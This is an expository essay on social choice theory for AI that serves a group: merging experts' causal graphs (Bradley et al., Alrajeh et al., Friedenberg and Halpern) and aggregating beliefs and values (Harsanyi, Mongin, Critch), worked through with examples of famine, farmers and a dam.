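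Universal domain is easier to give up if people agree on the order in which things happen. If everyone accepts the same order in time and thinks that causes come strictly before their effects, all the arrows point forward and no voting threshold can produce a loop. The experts in the table disagree about whether conflict comes before or after the harvest, but they could perhaps agree on an order if the variables had dates. This year's harvest could affect this year's famine, which could affect next year's conflict and then next year's harvest. The three experts may then find that they don't disagree. However, everyone would have to restate their model using a longer list of variables, and dates won't help if two experts disagree about which way the influence runs within a single season.

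Majority voting is also safe if people's opinions have a property called unidimensional alignment. This means that everybody can be placed in a row so that, for each arrow, the people who accept it are all to the left or all to the right of those who reject it. The majority graph is then the graph of the person in the middle or, in a group of even size, the arrows that the two middle people share. In the example where voting worked, the experts can be lined up with Expert 3 in the middle. The experts in the table can't be lined up, because each is the only one to reject one of the arrows in the loop, so whoever stands in the middle has people who accept that arrow on both sides. Who stands in the middle depends on everybody's opinions, so that person is not a dictator. But the designers can't make a population line up and can only hope that deliberation will bring it about.

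A high enough threshold also prevents loops. For m variables and n people, the group should accept an arrow only if more than (m − 1)/m × n people accept it. If the group accepted a loop, fewer than n/m people would reject each of its arrows. A loop has at most m arrows, so fewer than n people would reject at least one of them, and somebody would have to accept them all. That is impossible, because nobody's graph contains a loop. With 100 people and four variables, an arrow needs more than 75 votes, and with 20 variables it needs more than 95. When there are at least as many variables as people, as with three of each, an arrow needs everyone's vote. A model of everyday life would have thousands of variables, so even a fairly large group would need to be unanimous.

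This rule does not satisfy neutrality, and in practice it tends to produce a graph with few or no arrows. It can even leave out something that everyone believes. Suppose everyone in a group thinks that schooling raises income, but some think it does so through skills, others through contacts and others through credentials. No arrow gets enough votes, so the merged graph contains no path from schooling to income. Bradley and colleagues raise such cases but make no concrete proposal for handling them.

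The remaining options give up independence. Under a sequential priority rule, the group votes on one arrow at a time in a fixed order and rejects any arrow that would complete a loop with those already accepted. This always produces a loop-free graph, but the result can depend on the order, so whoever sets the order can choose the result. If the agency votes on the arrows in the table in the order Y → F, F → P, P → Y, it gets Expert 1's graph. If it starts with F → P and then P → Y, it gets Expert 2's, and if it starts with P → Y and then Y → F, it gets Expert 3's.

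A distance-based rule instead selects the loop-free graph with the smallest total distance from people's graphs, where the distance between two graphs is the number of arrows on which they disagree. The result will often be a compromise. In the famine example, however, the three experts' own graphs tie for first place with a total distance of 4 each, so the tie-breaking rule picks one expert's model and discards the others.

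Giving up independence also lets people gain by lying. List reports that a rule prevents this kind of manipulation if and only if it satisfies independence and never drops a judgement because more people support it. Suppose the agency votes in the order that favours Expert 1. Expert 3 wants P → Y in the graph, perhaps because it would justify spending on peacekeeping, but the vote on it comes too late. If Expert 3 pretends not to believe Y → F, that arrow fails, and then F → P and P → Y both pass. People who know that an AI will act on the merged model would have similar reasons to misreport their beliefs.

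### Why averaging probabilities is not enough

One might hope to skip the graph and merge only the probabilities. People's causal beliefs leave traces there. If someone thinks that drought and political instability don't affect each other and have no common cause, they will treat the two as independent, so that

Pr(drought and instability) = Pr(drought) × Pr(instability).

A pooling rule that kept every independence all the experts accept would preserve at least this consequence of their shared causal beliefs. Wagner (2011) notes in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation* that specialists in pooling have often recommended such rules.

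The best-known pooling rule takes a weighted average of people's probabilities. Except in trivially small cases, it is the only rule that meets two natural conditions. The group's probability for an event must depend only on individuals' probabilities for that event, and it must be zero if everyone's is zero. But averaging doesn't preserve independence. Suppose two experts both treat drought and instability as independent. One gives each event a probability of 0.8, and the other gives each 0.2. Their probabilities for both events happening are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. But the averaged probability of each event is 0.5, so independence would require 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The pooled probability of instability is 0.5 overall but 0.68 given a drought.

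With equal weights, the gap between the two figures is

(d₁ − d₂)(i₁ − i₂)/4

where d₁ and d₂ are the experts' probabilities for drought, and i₁ and i₂ their probabilities for instability. The gap is zero only if the experts agree about at least one of the events. Unequal weights have the same defect unless one expert gets all the weight.

The figure of 0.34 is reasonable for somebody who doesn't know which expert to trust, because they could take a drought as a sign that the pessimist is right about instability too. But the drought is then evidence about the experts, and 0.34 would be a bad guide to action. If the agency ended the effects of drought by irrigating the fields, it shouldn't expect more political stability, because both experts deny that drought affects stability.

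Other ways of averaging don't solve the problem in general. Geometric averaging, which multiplies probabilities, takes a root and rescales, gets this example right. But Bradley and colleagues report that *Further evidence against independence preservation in expert judgement synthesis* (Genest and Wagner, 1987) proved that many rules, including geometric averaging, fail to preserve independence in general. Genest and Wagner concluded that preserving independence is not a reasonable requirement. Bradley and colleagues disagree, at least when everyone accepts an independence for the same causal reason. People can also accept the same independence for different reasons. If X and Y are independent once Z is known, one person may think that X causes Y through Z, another that Y causes X through Z, and a third that none of them are connected. The probabilities alone can't distinguish these cases,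 so Bradley and colleagues merge the graphs first.

### Adding the probabilities to an agreed graph

Suppose the group has settled on a graph with the arrows R → Y, Y → P, Y → F and P → F. The probability of any combination of values is then a product with one factor for each variable, given its direct causes:

Pr(R, Y, P, F) = Pr(R) × Pr(Y | R) × Pr(P | Y) × Pr(F | Y, P)

The group pools each factor separately, for example by averaging, and then multiplies the results. The pooled model keeps every independence the graph implies. In the drought example, a graph with no connection between the two events gives a joint probability of 0.25, as both experts would want.

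Pooling by factors also lets the agency give the climatologist more weight on rainfall and the political scientist more weight on conflict, whereas ordinary linear pooling uses the same weights for every event. The experts' task is easier too. If each variable has two values, each expert states nine probabilities instead of 15, and no longer has to judge the chance of combinations such as high rainfall, a poor harvest, little conflict and severe famine.

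But some of the experts may reject the graph they have to fill in. Suppose one thinks that conflict ruins harvests and that harvests have no effect on conflict. She puts the chance of conflict at 0.3, and the chance of a poor harvest at 0.8 with conflict and 0.2 without it. The agency asks her how likely conflict is given a poor harvest. If this means how likely conflict is when she learns that the harvest was poor, Bayes' rule gives 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. If it means how likely conflict would be if an outside event ruined the harvest, her answer is still 0.3. Bradley and colleagues mention a third option, asking her to suppose that the group's graph is right, but they note that it is unclear whether her own model implies an answer to that. For choosing interventions, 0.3 seems the better answer. In any case, the agency must check that the experts answered the same question before it averages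 one's 0.3 with another's 0.63.

Mistakes in the graph also affect the merged probabilities. Every missing arrow can impose an independence, whether people rejected the arrow or the rule left it out for lack of votes. If the agency used unanimity on the graphs in the table, it would have to treat famine as independent of the harvest, whatever probabilities the experts gave. Bradley and colleagues leave open the problem of finding a rule that avoids loops without accepting too few arrows or too many.

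### Merging only compatible models

In *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020) merge causal models only where the models fit together. The models include structural equations as well as arrows, and different people's models can have different variables.

Suppose a householder's model goes straight from the thermostat dial to the room temperature, while an engineer's goes from the dial to the furnace's heat and then to the room temperature. They may simply be describing the same thing in different detail. Alrajeh and colleagues say that the engineer's model dominates the householder's with respect to room temperature if it meets these requirements:

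- Leave out the variables that only the engineer has, so that a path through them becomes a single arrow. The direct causes of room temperature are then the same as in the householder's model.
- In the engineer's model, outside factors affect room temperature only through those causes.
- If somebody sets all the other shared variables by hand, both models give the same room temperature.

If the engineer also includes the weather, the models will disagree during a cold snap. Alrajeh and colleagues allow for this with a weaker version, which requires the models to agree only while background factors that one model omits stay at default values, such as ordinary weather.

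Two models are fully compatible if they allow the same values for each shared variable and, for each shared variable that at least one of them explains, one model dominates the other, though which one dominates can differ between variables. The merged model contains everyone's variables and takes each equation from the model that dominates on that variable. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that the merged model has no loops. One of a person's variables affects another in the merged model, directly or indirectly, exactly when it does in that person's model. Everything a person's model implies about its variables also remains true, as long as the omitted background factors have their default values. For value transfer this is about as good as a merger could be, because people could keep stating their values in their own variables and the merged model would predict the same effects on those variables.

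Research on domestic violence provides a real example. In one model, arrest policy affects violence, violence affects whether the victim calls the police, and the call affects the chance of an arrest. Another model goes directly from violence to arrest, then to formal and informal sanctions and to repeat violence. The researchers who discussed these models had already combined them informally. Alrajeh and colleagues' method produces the same graph if the models' equations agree, but the researchers never wrote those equations down.

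A model merged in this way could even include a taniwha. In the Ngāti Naho's model, a road's route might affect the taniwha's anger, which in turn affects crashes, while in the engineers' model the route affects crashes directly. If the two models predicted the same crashes for every route, the Ngāti Naho's model would dominate on crashes, so the merged model would include the taniwha. If the engineers instead thought that a better-built road on the same route would be safe and the Ngāti Naho didn't, the models would be incompatible.

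Alrajeh and colleagues argue that their method satisfies all of Bradley and colleagues' conditions except neutrality. When two models have the same variables, the merged model contains an arrow only if both models do, which they consider reasonable. But the method also seems to violate universal domain as Bradley and colleagues meant it, because it has no output when models are incompatible. On a common list of variables, which the theorem assumes, two compatible models must be identical. There are no extra variables for a path to run through, so dominance requires the same direct causes and the same equation for every variable. The method can therefore combine the models of people who have noticed different parts of the world, but it can't settle disagreements about the same part. For example, the feedback and valve theories of the thermostat predict different amounts of heat for the same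 dial setting and room temperature, so the method can't merge them.

The method also fails on a simple disagreement about famine. One expert thinks conflict affects famine only through crop yield, while another thinks it affects famine directly and does not affect crop yield. Neither model dominates the other on crop yield or on famine, so the method cannot merge them.

### Partial mergers and a probability over models

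Some models fail the full test only because people have listed different causes. Alrajeh and colleagues reconstructed two models of how prisoners become radicalised, one for a Pennsylvania prison and one for prisons in Texas. In both, radicalisation depends on order in the prison, the boundary between the prison and radicalising communities, and missionary leadership inside. In the Pennsylvania model, order depends on corruption, lax management and prisoners' freedom to move around. In the Texas model, it depends on rapid growth in prisoner numbers, prisoners' help in keeping order, and deprivation. A partial merger gives order all six causes, but the merged equation for order is defined only when one model's causes stay at their defaults, because neither model covers what would happen if, say, management became lax while numbers were also growing fast. It's better for the AI to leave that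 gap in its model than to fill it with an equation nobody proposed.

One can also split the models into blocks and merge the compatible ones. The blocks about the prison boundary are compatible even though those about order are not. A policymaker could therefore use both models to conclude that rules about street clothing or religious leaders would affect the boundary.

Where models remain incompatible, Alrajeh and colleagues assign a probability to each candidate instead of producing a single output. The policymaker first states how likely each expert is to be right. For each group of experts whose models are compatible, she multiplies the chances that those experts are right by the chances that the others are wrong. She then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

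In their famine example, one expert thinks that conflict works through harvests and has a confidence of 0.4. A second thinks that conflict causes famine directly, with a confidence of 0.6. A third agrees with the second but adds that government corruption causes conflict, with a confidence of 0.5. The second and third experts' models are compatible, and merging them simply gives the third's. The unscaled product for the case where exactly those two are right is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.18. All four products add up to 0.56, so the results are:

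| Experts who are right | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only the expert who thinks conflict works through harvests | 0.14 |
| Only the expert who thinks conflict works directly | 0.32 |
| Only the expert who adds corruption | 0.21 |
| The last two together | 0.32 |

The probability that an intervention works is the sum of the probabilities of the models in which it works. Protecting farmland from the fighting would reduce famine only in the first model, so it has a 0.14 probability of working. Reducing corruption could help only in the models that include corruption, which have a total probability of 0.54.

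The calculation treats each expert's chance of being right as independent of the others', which is doubtful if they trained together or read the same newspapers. It also becomes impractical for large groups, since 30 people with compatible models would give more than a billion possible groups to consider. Alrajeh and colleagues expect only a few experts, but an AI acting for a population would have many more. The calculation also produces a set of models with different variables, so the designers still have to decide what someone's concern about corruption means in a model that has no variable for corruption.

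### Experts with different focus areas

One person may leave an arrow out of a causal model because they looked for an effect and found none, while another may leave out the same arrow because they never considered it. In *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2018) therefore record which variables each expert considered as possible causes of each variable C. This set is the expert's focus for C.

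One expert's model can explain another's with respect to a variable C if three conditions hold. Both models must allow the same values for C. The first expert must have considered at least everything that the second did. Finally, whatever value of C the second model gives when somebody sets the variables in its focus, the first model must give the same value under some background conditions. If, for every shared variable, one of the two models can explain the other, the merged model takes that variable's equation from the explaining model.

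In their example, a chemical reaction needs a large enough total of two substances, A and B. One expert has studied the reaction and knows the total needed is 9 when it's freezing, 5 when it's cool and 4 when it's hot. The other has studied how B forms and knows that freezing adds 2 units of it, but thinks a total of 5 is always enough. The reaction expert can explain her colleague's threshold by supposing it was cool when he looked. He can explain why she never saw B increase by supposing it wasn't freezing when she looked. The merged model takes the thresholds from her model and the production of B from his. Under Alrajeh and colleagues' test, the two models would be incompatible.

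This kind of merger overrules people more readily. Suppose it's freezing, and there are 3 units of A and an initial 3 of B. The expert on B expects 5 units of B, which makes a total of 8, and so predicts a reaction. The merged model also gives a total of 8, but in that model a reaction requires 9, so it predicts none. The merged model's prediction is probably right, given what the reaction expert knows. But someone whose values depend on the reaction can end up with different predictions from those in their own model, and should be able to object.

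The merged model can also contain a loop. Suppose one expert has A → B and C → D, the other has B → C and D → A, and each takes the rest as given. The merged model then runs from A through B, C and D back to A. As a quick test, Friedenberg and Halpern suggest overlaying the two graphs. If the combined graph has no loop, the merged model won't have one either. If it does have a loop, the merged model may still have none, because merging can remove arrows. In other cases the equations clash. One expert may have C depend on whether A and B differ, while the other sets both A and B equal to D. In the merged model A and B can then never differ, so it can't account for results that require them to differ. Friedenberg and Halpern treat such models as incompatible and recommend more experiments.

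A more general worry is that a model with a flexible enough hidden variable can explain almost anything. In one of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, C is the sum of three quantities in one expert's model, and in another's it equals a variable D. The model with D can explain every result, but only if D takes the right value each time. Friedenberg and Halpern measure how many different background conditions an explanation needs and suggest giving complicated mergers less weight. The decision-maker chooses how much less, and the choice matters a lot. In one worked example, dividing by a merger's complexity gives a confidence of 0.28, while an exponential penalty gives 0.03.

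### Checks before using a merged model

Bradley and colleagues' theorem, the ways around it and their pooling method all assume that everyone uses the same list of variables. Someone has to write that list before the merger begins, and whoever does so influences the result. Alrajeh and colleagues and Friedenberg and Halpern don't need a common list. However, Alrajeh and colleagues state explicitly that two experts who use the same variable must mean the same thing by it, and Friedenberg and Halpern's method also depends on this. The survey respondents who disagreed about what counts as smoking a cigarette would break this assumption without anyone noticing. So for every shared variable name, the designers should ask people about a few borderline cases before comparing any arrows.

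They should also find out why people disagree, as Friedenberg and Halpern advise, because the right way to merge the models depends on the reason. Alrajeh and colleagues' method is suitable when one person's model is more detailed, and the focus method is suitable when someone never considered a possible cause. If both people considered the same cause and reached opposite conclusions, neither method will help, but an experiment might.

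The designers can rerun the merger with a different voting order, tie-breaking rule and levels of confidence in the experts to see whether the graph or the recommended interventions change. If the recommendation depends on who set the agenda, as it can in the famine example, the group hasn't really endorsed it. They can also ask each person what they expect some important interventions to do and compare the answers with the merged model's predictions. If everyone expects an effect that the merged model lacks, as with schooling and income, the merging rule has probably wrongly discarded it.

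Lastly, someone should check the merged model for every variable that anybody values, since a model can predict famine accurately and still omit what one villager most feared losing. Merging may have removed the variable, disconnected it from anything the AI can influence, or left gaps in its equation.

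## Giving a group one set of beliefs and one set of values

An AI with a merged causal model can predict what its actions would do, but it can't choose between them without knowing what the group wants. The usual method combines everyone's probabilities into one set of beliefs and everyone's utilities into one set of values, then picks the option with the highest expected utility. This works when people agree about the probabilities, but when they disagree, it conflicts with the Pareto principle that a group should prefer whatever all its members prefer.

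Two farmers on opposite sides of a valley can illustrate both cases. A dam would send all the water either east or west, and nobody would know which until someone built it. The farmer who got the water would gain 1 and the other 0. The farmers could instead dig small channels, which would give each of them 0.6 for certain.

### When people share their beliefs

If both farmers think the water is equally likely to go either way, each expects 0.5 from the dam, and both prefer the channels. If both think it has a 0.9 chance of going east, the eastern farmer expects 0.9 and the western farmer 0.1. They then disagree about the dam only because each wants the water for himself.

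John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 covers groups like these. He assumed that every member maximises expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

plus a constant that makes no difference to any choice. The argument goes roughly like this:

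1. If two options give every member the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so the group is too. The group's score for an option therefore depends only on the list of members' expected utilities.
2. Suppose a coin toss decides between two options. Each member's expected utility for the toss is the average of the expected utilities for the two options. Since the group also maximises expected utility, its score for the toss is the average of its two scores.
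3. A score that always averages in this way must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

Indifference alone allows negative weights. To exclude them, one also has to require that the group prefers whatever everyone prefers.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, point out that Harsanyi's framework does not allow for differences in belief, because everyone faces the same lotteries at the same odds. When people do agree on the odds, his theorem is very useful. If the farmers agree on a 0.9 chance of the water going east, and the group adds their utilities with equal weight, the dam scores 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 and the channels score 1.2. The dam would win only if the eastern farmer's weight were more than 5/3 times the western farmer's.

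### Weights and Arrow's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. It also doesn't determine what equal weights would mean, because a person's choices fix a utility function only up to its scale and zero point. If we multiply all the western farmer's utilities by ten, he will make the same choices, but a group that adds up utilities will give him ten times the influence. Somebody has to judge how much one person's gain matters compared with another's.

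One convention rescales each person's utilities so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1. The farmers' figures already fit it. But it gives a farmer who would be ruined without water no more weight than a neighbour who wants it for his roses.

A group can use a weighted sum without contradicting Arrow's theorem, which leaves only dictatorship when all its conditions hold. A weighted sum breaks one of them, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that the group's ranking of two options may depend only on how each member ranks those two. When the farmers agree that the water will probably go east, the eastern farmer ranks the dam first and the western farmer ranks the channels first. The channels have the higher total, 1.2 to 1.0. If both farmers valued the channels at only 0.2, each would still rank the options as before, but the dam would have the higher total,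 1.0 to 0.4. Arrow's condition forbids this reversal because only the strength of the preferences has changed.

Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, blames Arrow's adoption of the condition on logical positivism, which dismissed unverifiable claims as meaningless. Like many others, he thinks the condition is a mistake, and he objects to reading the theorem as a disturbing paradox. If an AI's designers are willing to compare gains between people, Arrow's theorem doesn't stop them from using a weighted sum. If they refuse, knowing how strongly each person feels on that person's own scale won't help, because changing one person's scale could change the result.

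### When people's beliefs differ

Now suppose each farmer gives a 0.9 chance to the water coming to his own side. Each expects 0.9 from the dam, which is more than 0.6, so both want the dam. But if the group gives the farmers equal weight and uses a single probability p that the water goes east, the dam scores

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1.0

and the channels still score 1.2. No choice of p makes any difference, because exactly one farmer gets the water either way. The group must reject a project that all its members want.

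Unequal weights can make the group choose the dam. If the eastern farmer has a weight of 0.7 and the group adopts his beliefs, the dam scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, against 0.6 for the channels. But the group will then violate the Pareto principle in other choices. Suppose somebody offers the western farmer a side bet in which he gains 1 if the water goes west and loses 2 if it goes east. He expects to gain 0.7. The group, which thinks the water will probably go east, scores the bet at 0.3 × (0.1 − 1.8) = −0.51 and turns it down, although he wants it and his neighbour is indifferent. If the offer also includes a gift of 0.1 to the eastern farmer, both farmers will want it, and the group will still refuse.

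The same kind of bet gives a general proof. Assume that for every member there are some outcomes that matter only to that member.

1. When outcomes are certain, nobody can disagree about the odds, so Harsanyi's argument applies and the group's utility is a weighted sum.
2. Take any member with a positive weight, and consider bets that affect only that member. Everybody else is indifferent, so the group has to rank the bets as that member does.
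3. The member ranks them with his own probabilities and the group ranks them with its probabilities. The two rankings match on every possible bet only if the probabilities are the same.
4. The group therefore shares the beliefs of every member who has any weight. If no two members have the same beliefs, only one of them can have any weight.

Hylland and Zeckhauser proved an early result of this kind in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (1979). They considered procedures that base the group's beliefs only on the members' beliefs and its values only on the members' values. If such a procedure also preserves any belief that everyone shares, and always leads to a choice where making one member better off would make another worse off, it must take the group's beliefs from one person.

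Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved a related result for a fixed group, so the result doesn't depend on how the procedure would treat other groups. He used the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person's choices reveal both a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome. If the group's choices also fit this framework and the group prefers whatever all its members strictly prefer, one member dictates the group's preferences. A stronger version of the Pareto principle also requires the group to side with anyone who has a preference when everyone else is indifferent. This gives every member a positive weight, which rules out a dictator, so no solution exists.

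Mongin's theorem needs technical conditions that exclude some easy cases. If all members have the same values, for example, the group can use any average of their beliefs, because an option that is better by every member's probabilities is also better by the average. The impossibility arises when members differ in both beliefs and values, as they do in most groups. The farmers could agree about causes and draw identical causal graphs, which would avoid the impossibility theorem for merging graphs, but they would still face Mongin's theorem.

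### Leaving some options unranked

The theorem assumes that everyone has an exact probability for everything and that the group can rank any two options. Few people would claim to know that the chance of the water going east is 0.9 rather than 0.85. In a model with weaker assumptions, each person has a range of plausible probabilities and prefers one option to another only if the first is better at every probability in that range. Otherwise the person leaves the two options unranked, and the group may do the same.

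In a group of this kind, the Pareto principle requires the group's range of probabilities to lie inside the range of every member who has a positive weight. This is the central theorem of Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014), as restated in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025). Suppose the eastern farmer accepts any probability from 0.4 to 0.9 that the water goes east, and the western farmer any from 0.1 to 0.6. A group with a range of 0.4 to 0.6 can give weight to both. The farmers also no longer agree on the dam, because each accepts that the chance of the water coming to him might be only 0.4. If they hold exactly 0.9 and 0.1, however, their beliefs don't overlap, and one of them gets no weight. Allowing the group to stay silent doesn't help, since the Pareto principle requires a verdict whenever the members agree.

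Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that even an overlap isn't enough if people find some probabilities more plausible than others. In his model, each person attaches a penalty c(p) to every probability distribution p. The penalty is 0 for the most plausible distributions and higher for less plausible ones. A person judges option f at least as good as g if, for every p,

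E_p[u(f)] + c(p) ≥ E_p[u(g)]

where E_p is the expected value under p. A large penalty makes the inequality easy to satisfy, so an implausible distribution rarely stands in the way of a judgement. Nakamura proves that, under the Pareto principle, the group's utility is again a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its penalty for each p must be at least as large as each member's penalty multiplied by that member's weight.

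Now suppose the eastern farmer finds 0.51 the most plausible chance of the water going east and the western farmer finds 0.49 the most plausible, and each considers the other's figure almost as good. Whatever p is, at least one of them penalizes it. If both had positive weights, the group's penalty would be above zero for every p, but in the model it must be zero for some p. One farmer must therefore get no weight. In general, the group can't give everyone positive weight unless some probability distribution is most plausible to all of them.

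Real people's best guesses will nearly always differ a little, but the theorem does not distinguish small violations of the Pareto principle from large ones. If the farmers' beliefs were 0.51 and 0.49 and the group used 0.5, the group would overrule them only on bets they expected to gain very little from. An AI's designers could reasonably accept that. But with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1, the group overrules the farmers on something as important as the dam.

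Kurata and Nakamura consider the converse of the Pareto principle, which says that if no member judges X at least as good as Y, the group shouldn't either. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, both put the chance of a certain state of the world somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. A reform would give Ann a utility of 30 in that state and −70 otherwise, and the reverse for Bob. The status quo gives each of them 0. Ann can't judge the status quo at least as good as the reform, because at 0.8 she expects 10 from the reform. Bob can't either, because at 0.2 he expects 10. The principle therefore forbids the group from judging the status quo at least as good. A group that averaged their utilities would violate this, because the average under the reform is −20 in either state. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, in most cases, the principle gives weight to only one member's values, even when everyone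 has the same range of beliefs.

In practice, an AI that has to act also can't leave the dam and the channels unranked forever, because doing nothing is a choice too. It would need a further rule, such as one that scores each option by a mixture of its best and worst expected utility over the group's range.

### Spurious unanimity

One could instead give up part of the Pareto principle. In the dam example, the farmers agree because each expects to win at the other's expense. Gilboa and colleagues compare such cases to a duel. Two gentlemen each value winning at 1, backing out at 0 and being killed at −5. Each believes he has at least an 85% chance of winning, so both expect to gain and want to fight. Their beliefs can't both be right, and they wouldn't fight if their beliefs were similar.

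Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997) gives a less violent example. The people of a small, poor country all want a bridge to their rich neighbour. Some want it because they expect an influx of goods and people to end the old way of life, which they would welcome. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to make things a little more convenient without bringing that influx. Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't cite this agreement as a reason to build the bridge. An observer who acts for a group needs reasons beyond a bare preference. Those reasons have to come from the members, and here the members' reasons conflict. The argument is only against treating the agreement as decisive, so the bridge could still be justified on other grounds.

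Mongin shows that in Savage's framework, two people will have infinitely many such cases if their beliefs differ at all and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. Suppose they put the chance of the water going east at 0.9 and 0.8. They can still take opposite sides of a bet that the water will go east and a spinner with a 59% chance of stopping on red will stop on red, because the first person thinks the chance of both happening is 0.53 and the second thinks it is 0.47.

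Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply the Pareto principle only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be indifferent too. They prove that a group meets this condition exactly when its utility is a linear combination of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a linear combination of the members' probabilities. The result about utility is Harsanyi's theorem again. The result about beliefs is more surprising, but a simple case helps explain it. If everyone gives an event a probability of one half, everyone is indifferent between betting on it and betting against it. The group must then be indifferent, so it also gives the event one half. The proof extends this to all events.

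The farmers, as a group, could average 0.9 and 0.1 to get 0.5, give each farmer equal weight, and choose the channels. The restricted principle allows this because the farmers disagree about what the dam will do. It also allows a dictator, although stronger conditions can make every weight positive.

This escape leads back to averaging probabilities, which doesn't preserve independence, as the drought example showed. Averaging also mishandles new evidence. Suppose a survey produces a result that is three times as likely if the water will go east. The eastern farmer's probability rises from 0.9 to 0.96 and the western farmer's from 0.1 to 0.25, so the average becomes 0.61. But a group that starts at 0.5 and learns from the same survey should move to 0.75. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, finds that a group can both maximise expected utility and learn properly from evidence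 if it adds up values but combines beliefs geometrically. In the example, the group's odds are the square root of the product of the farmers' odds, which gives a probability of 0.5 before the survey and 0.75 after it. Under a modest form of the Pareto principle and a continuity condition, only rules of this type work. However, geometric averaging doesn't preserve independence in general either.

### Replies to the argument from spurious unanimity

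Even agreement based on shared beliefs can mislead. In Mongin's counterexample, two people each draw a ball from an urn in which few of the balls, say 5%, are white. Neither sees the other's draw, and each estimates the chance that the number of white balls drawn is even. A person who draws a white ball puts that chance at 0.05, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both people report 0.05, an observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even. But under the restricted Pareto principle, the group must also put the chance at 0.05, because both people do.

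Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, object on similar grounds. The group can end up with a preference that everyone would reject after pooling their private information. A planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the restricted principle could have pooled that information instead. An AI that polled people separately would be in the same position, and it would throw away evidence if it treated their answers as votes.

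It is also unclear why differences in belief should matter but not differences in taste. Mongin accepts that his argument applies to both. In another version of the bridge story, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One faction wants the first effect and tolerates the second, while the other has the opposite preference, so they support the bridge for opposite reasons. If such agreement doesn't count in the bridge's favor, Harsanyi's use of the Pareto principle is questionable even when everyone shares the same beliefs. Most people would probably call this agreement an ordinary compromise and say that the bridge should go ahead.

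Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, offer a reason to treat the two cases differently, because tastes can't be wrong, but when two people's beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken. They propose that unanimity should count only if some single belief would justify everyone's preference. The farmers' agreement on the dam doesn't count, because a single belief would have to give the water more than a 0.6 chance of going east and more than a 0.6 chance of going west. But if the channels gave each farmer a utility of only 0.4, a shared belief of 0.5 would lead both to choose the dam, and their agreement would count even though they believe 0.9 and 0.1. This seems about right, since the dam would then also have the higher sum of utilities, 1.0 compared with 0.8. Kurata and Nakamura discuss a stricter test, in which each person must still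 prefer the option after adopting anyone else's beliefs, and the dam would fail it whether the channels gave 0.6 or 0.4.

All of these tests assume that one can separate beliefs from values. Some economists apply the Pareto principle only to final outcomes, after the uncertainty has gone, and let the group's probabilities come from elsewhere (perhaps the AI itself). One criticism, which Mongin finds powerful, is that no outcome is really final. The example treats getting the water as worth 1, but its value depends on the weather, pests and crop prices, and the farmers may disagree about all of these. The problem is worse for latent variables such as fairness or a taniwha's anger, because a person's valuation of them includes much of that person's world model.

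The farmers may not be persuaded by this, because both want the dam and neither would think that an AI that digs channels instead is serving him. If they can choose whether to share an AI, they may prefer to have one each.

### Shifting weight towards the better predictor

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) starts from the practical concern that if two countries can't agree on a policy for a shared AI, they will race to build separate ones. Critch therefore keeps the full Pareto principle and asks what an AI would have to do to satisfy it. The AI's policy, its plan for what to do after every possible series of observations, must be Pareto optimal. This means that no other policy would raise one party's expected utility without lowering another's, where each party's expected utility is calculated from that party's own beliefs.

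Any such policy maximises a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, each computed with that party's own beliefs. If each farmer has a weight of 0.5, the dam scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9 and the channels score 0.6, so the AI builds the dam, as both farmers want.

The surprise comes later. After the AI has taken some actions a and made some observations o, its policy is still optimal only if it weights each person i in proportion to

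wᵢ × Prᵢ(o | do(a))

which is the person's original weight multiplied by the probability that the person gave to those observations. Suppose the AI builds the dam and the water goes east. The eastern farmer gave this a probability of 0.9 and the western farmer 0.1, so the products are 0.45 and 0.05. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights have moved from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1. In every later decision, the eastern farmer's wishes count nine times as much as his neighbour's.

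Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, use the example of a cake to show why fixed weights can do worse than weights that change with what the robot observes. Alice and Bob each value half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If a robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot with fixed weights between one third and two thirds will always split the cake, which gives each person 20. With more lopsided weights, it will always give the whole cake to the same person. Neither Alice nor Bob cares about the colour, but both expect to gain by betting on it. When people have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed and the result reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

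This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the AI no longer has one set of beliefs and one separate set of values. Mathematically, it acts as if a hidden coin flip had decided both how the world works and whose values are correct. Either the eastern farmer is right about the water and his utility is the one to maximise, or the same is true of the western farmer. Evidence about the water is then also evidence about whose values are correct. Critch calls the coin a fiction and notes that many people would call this mixing of facts and values a category mistake.

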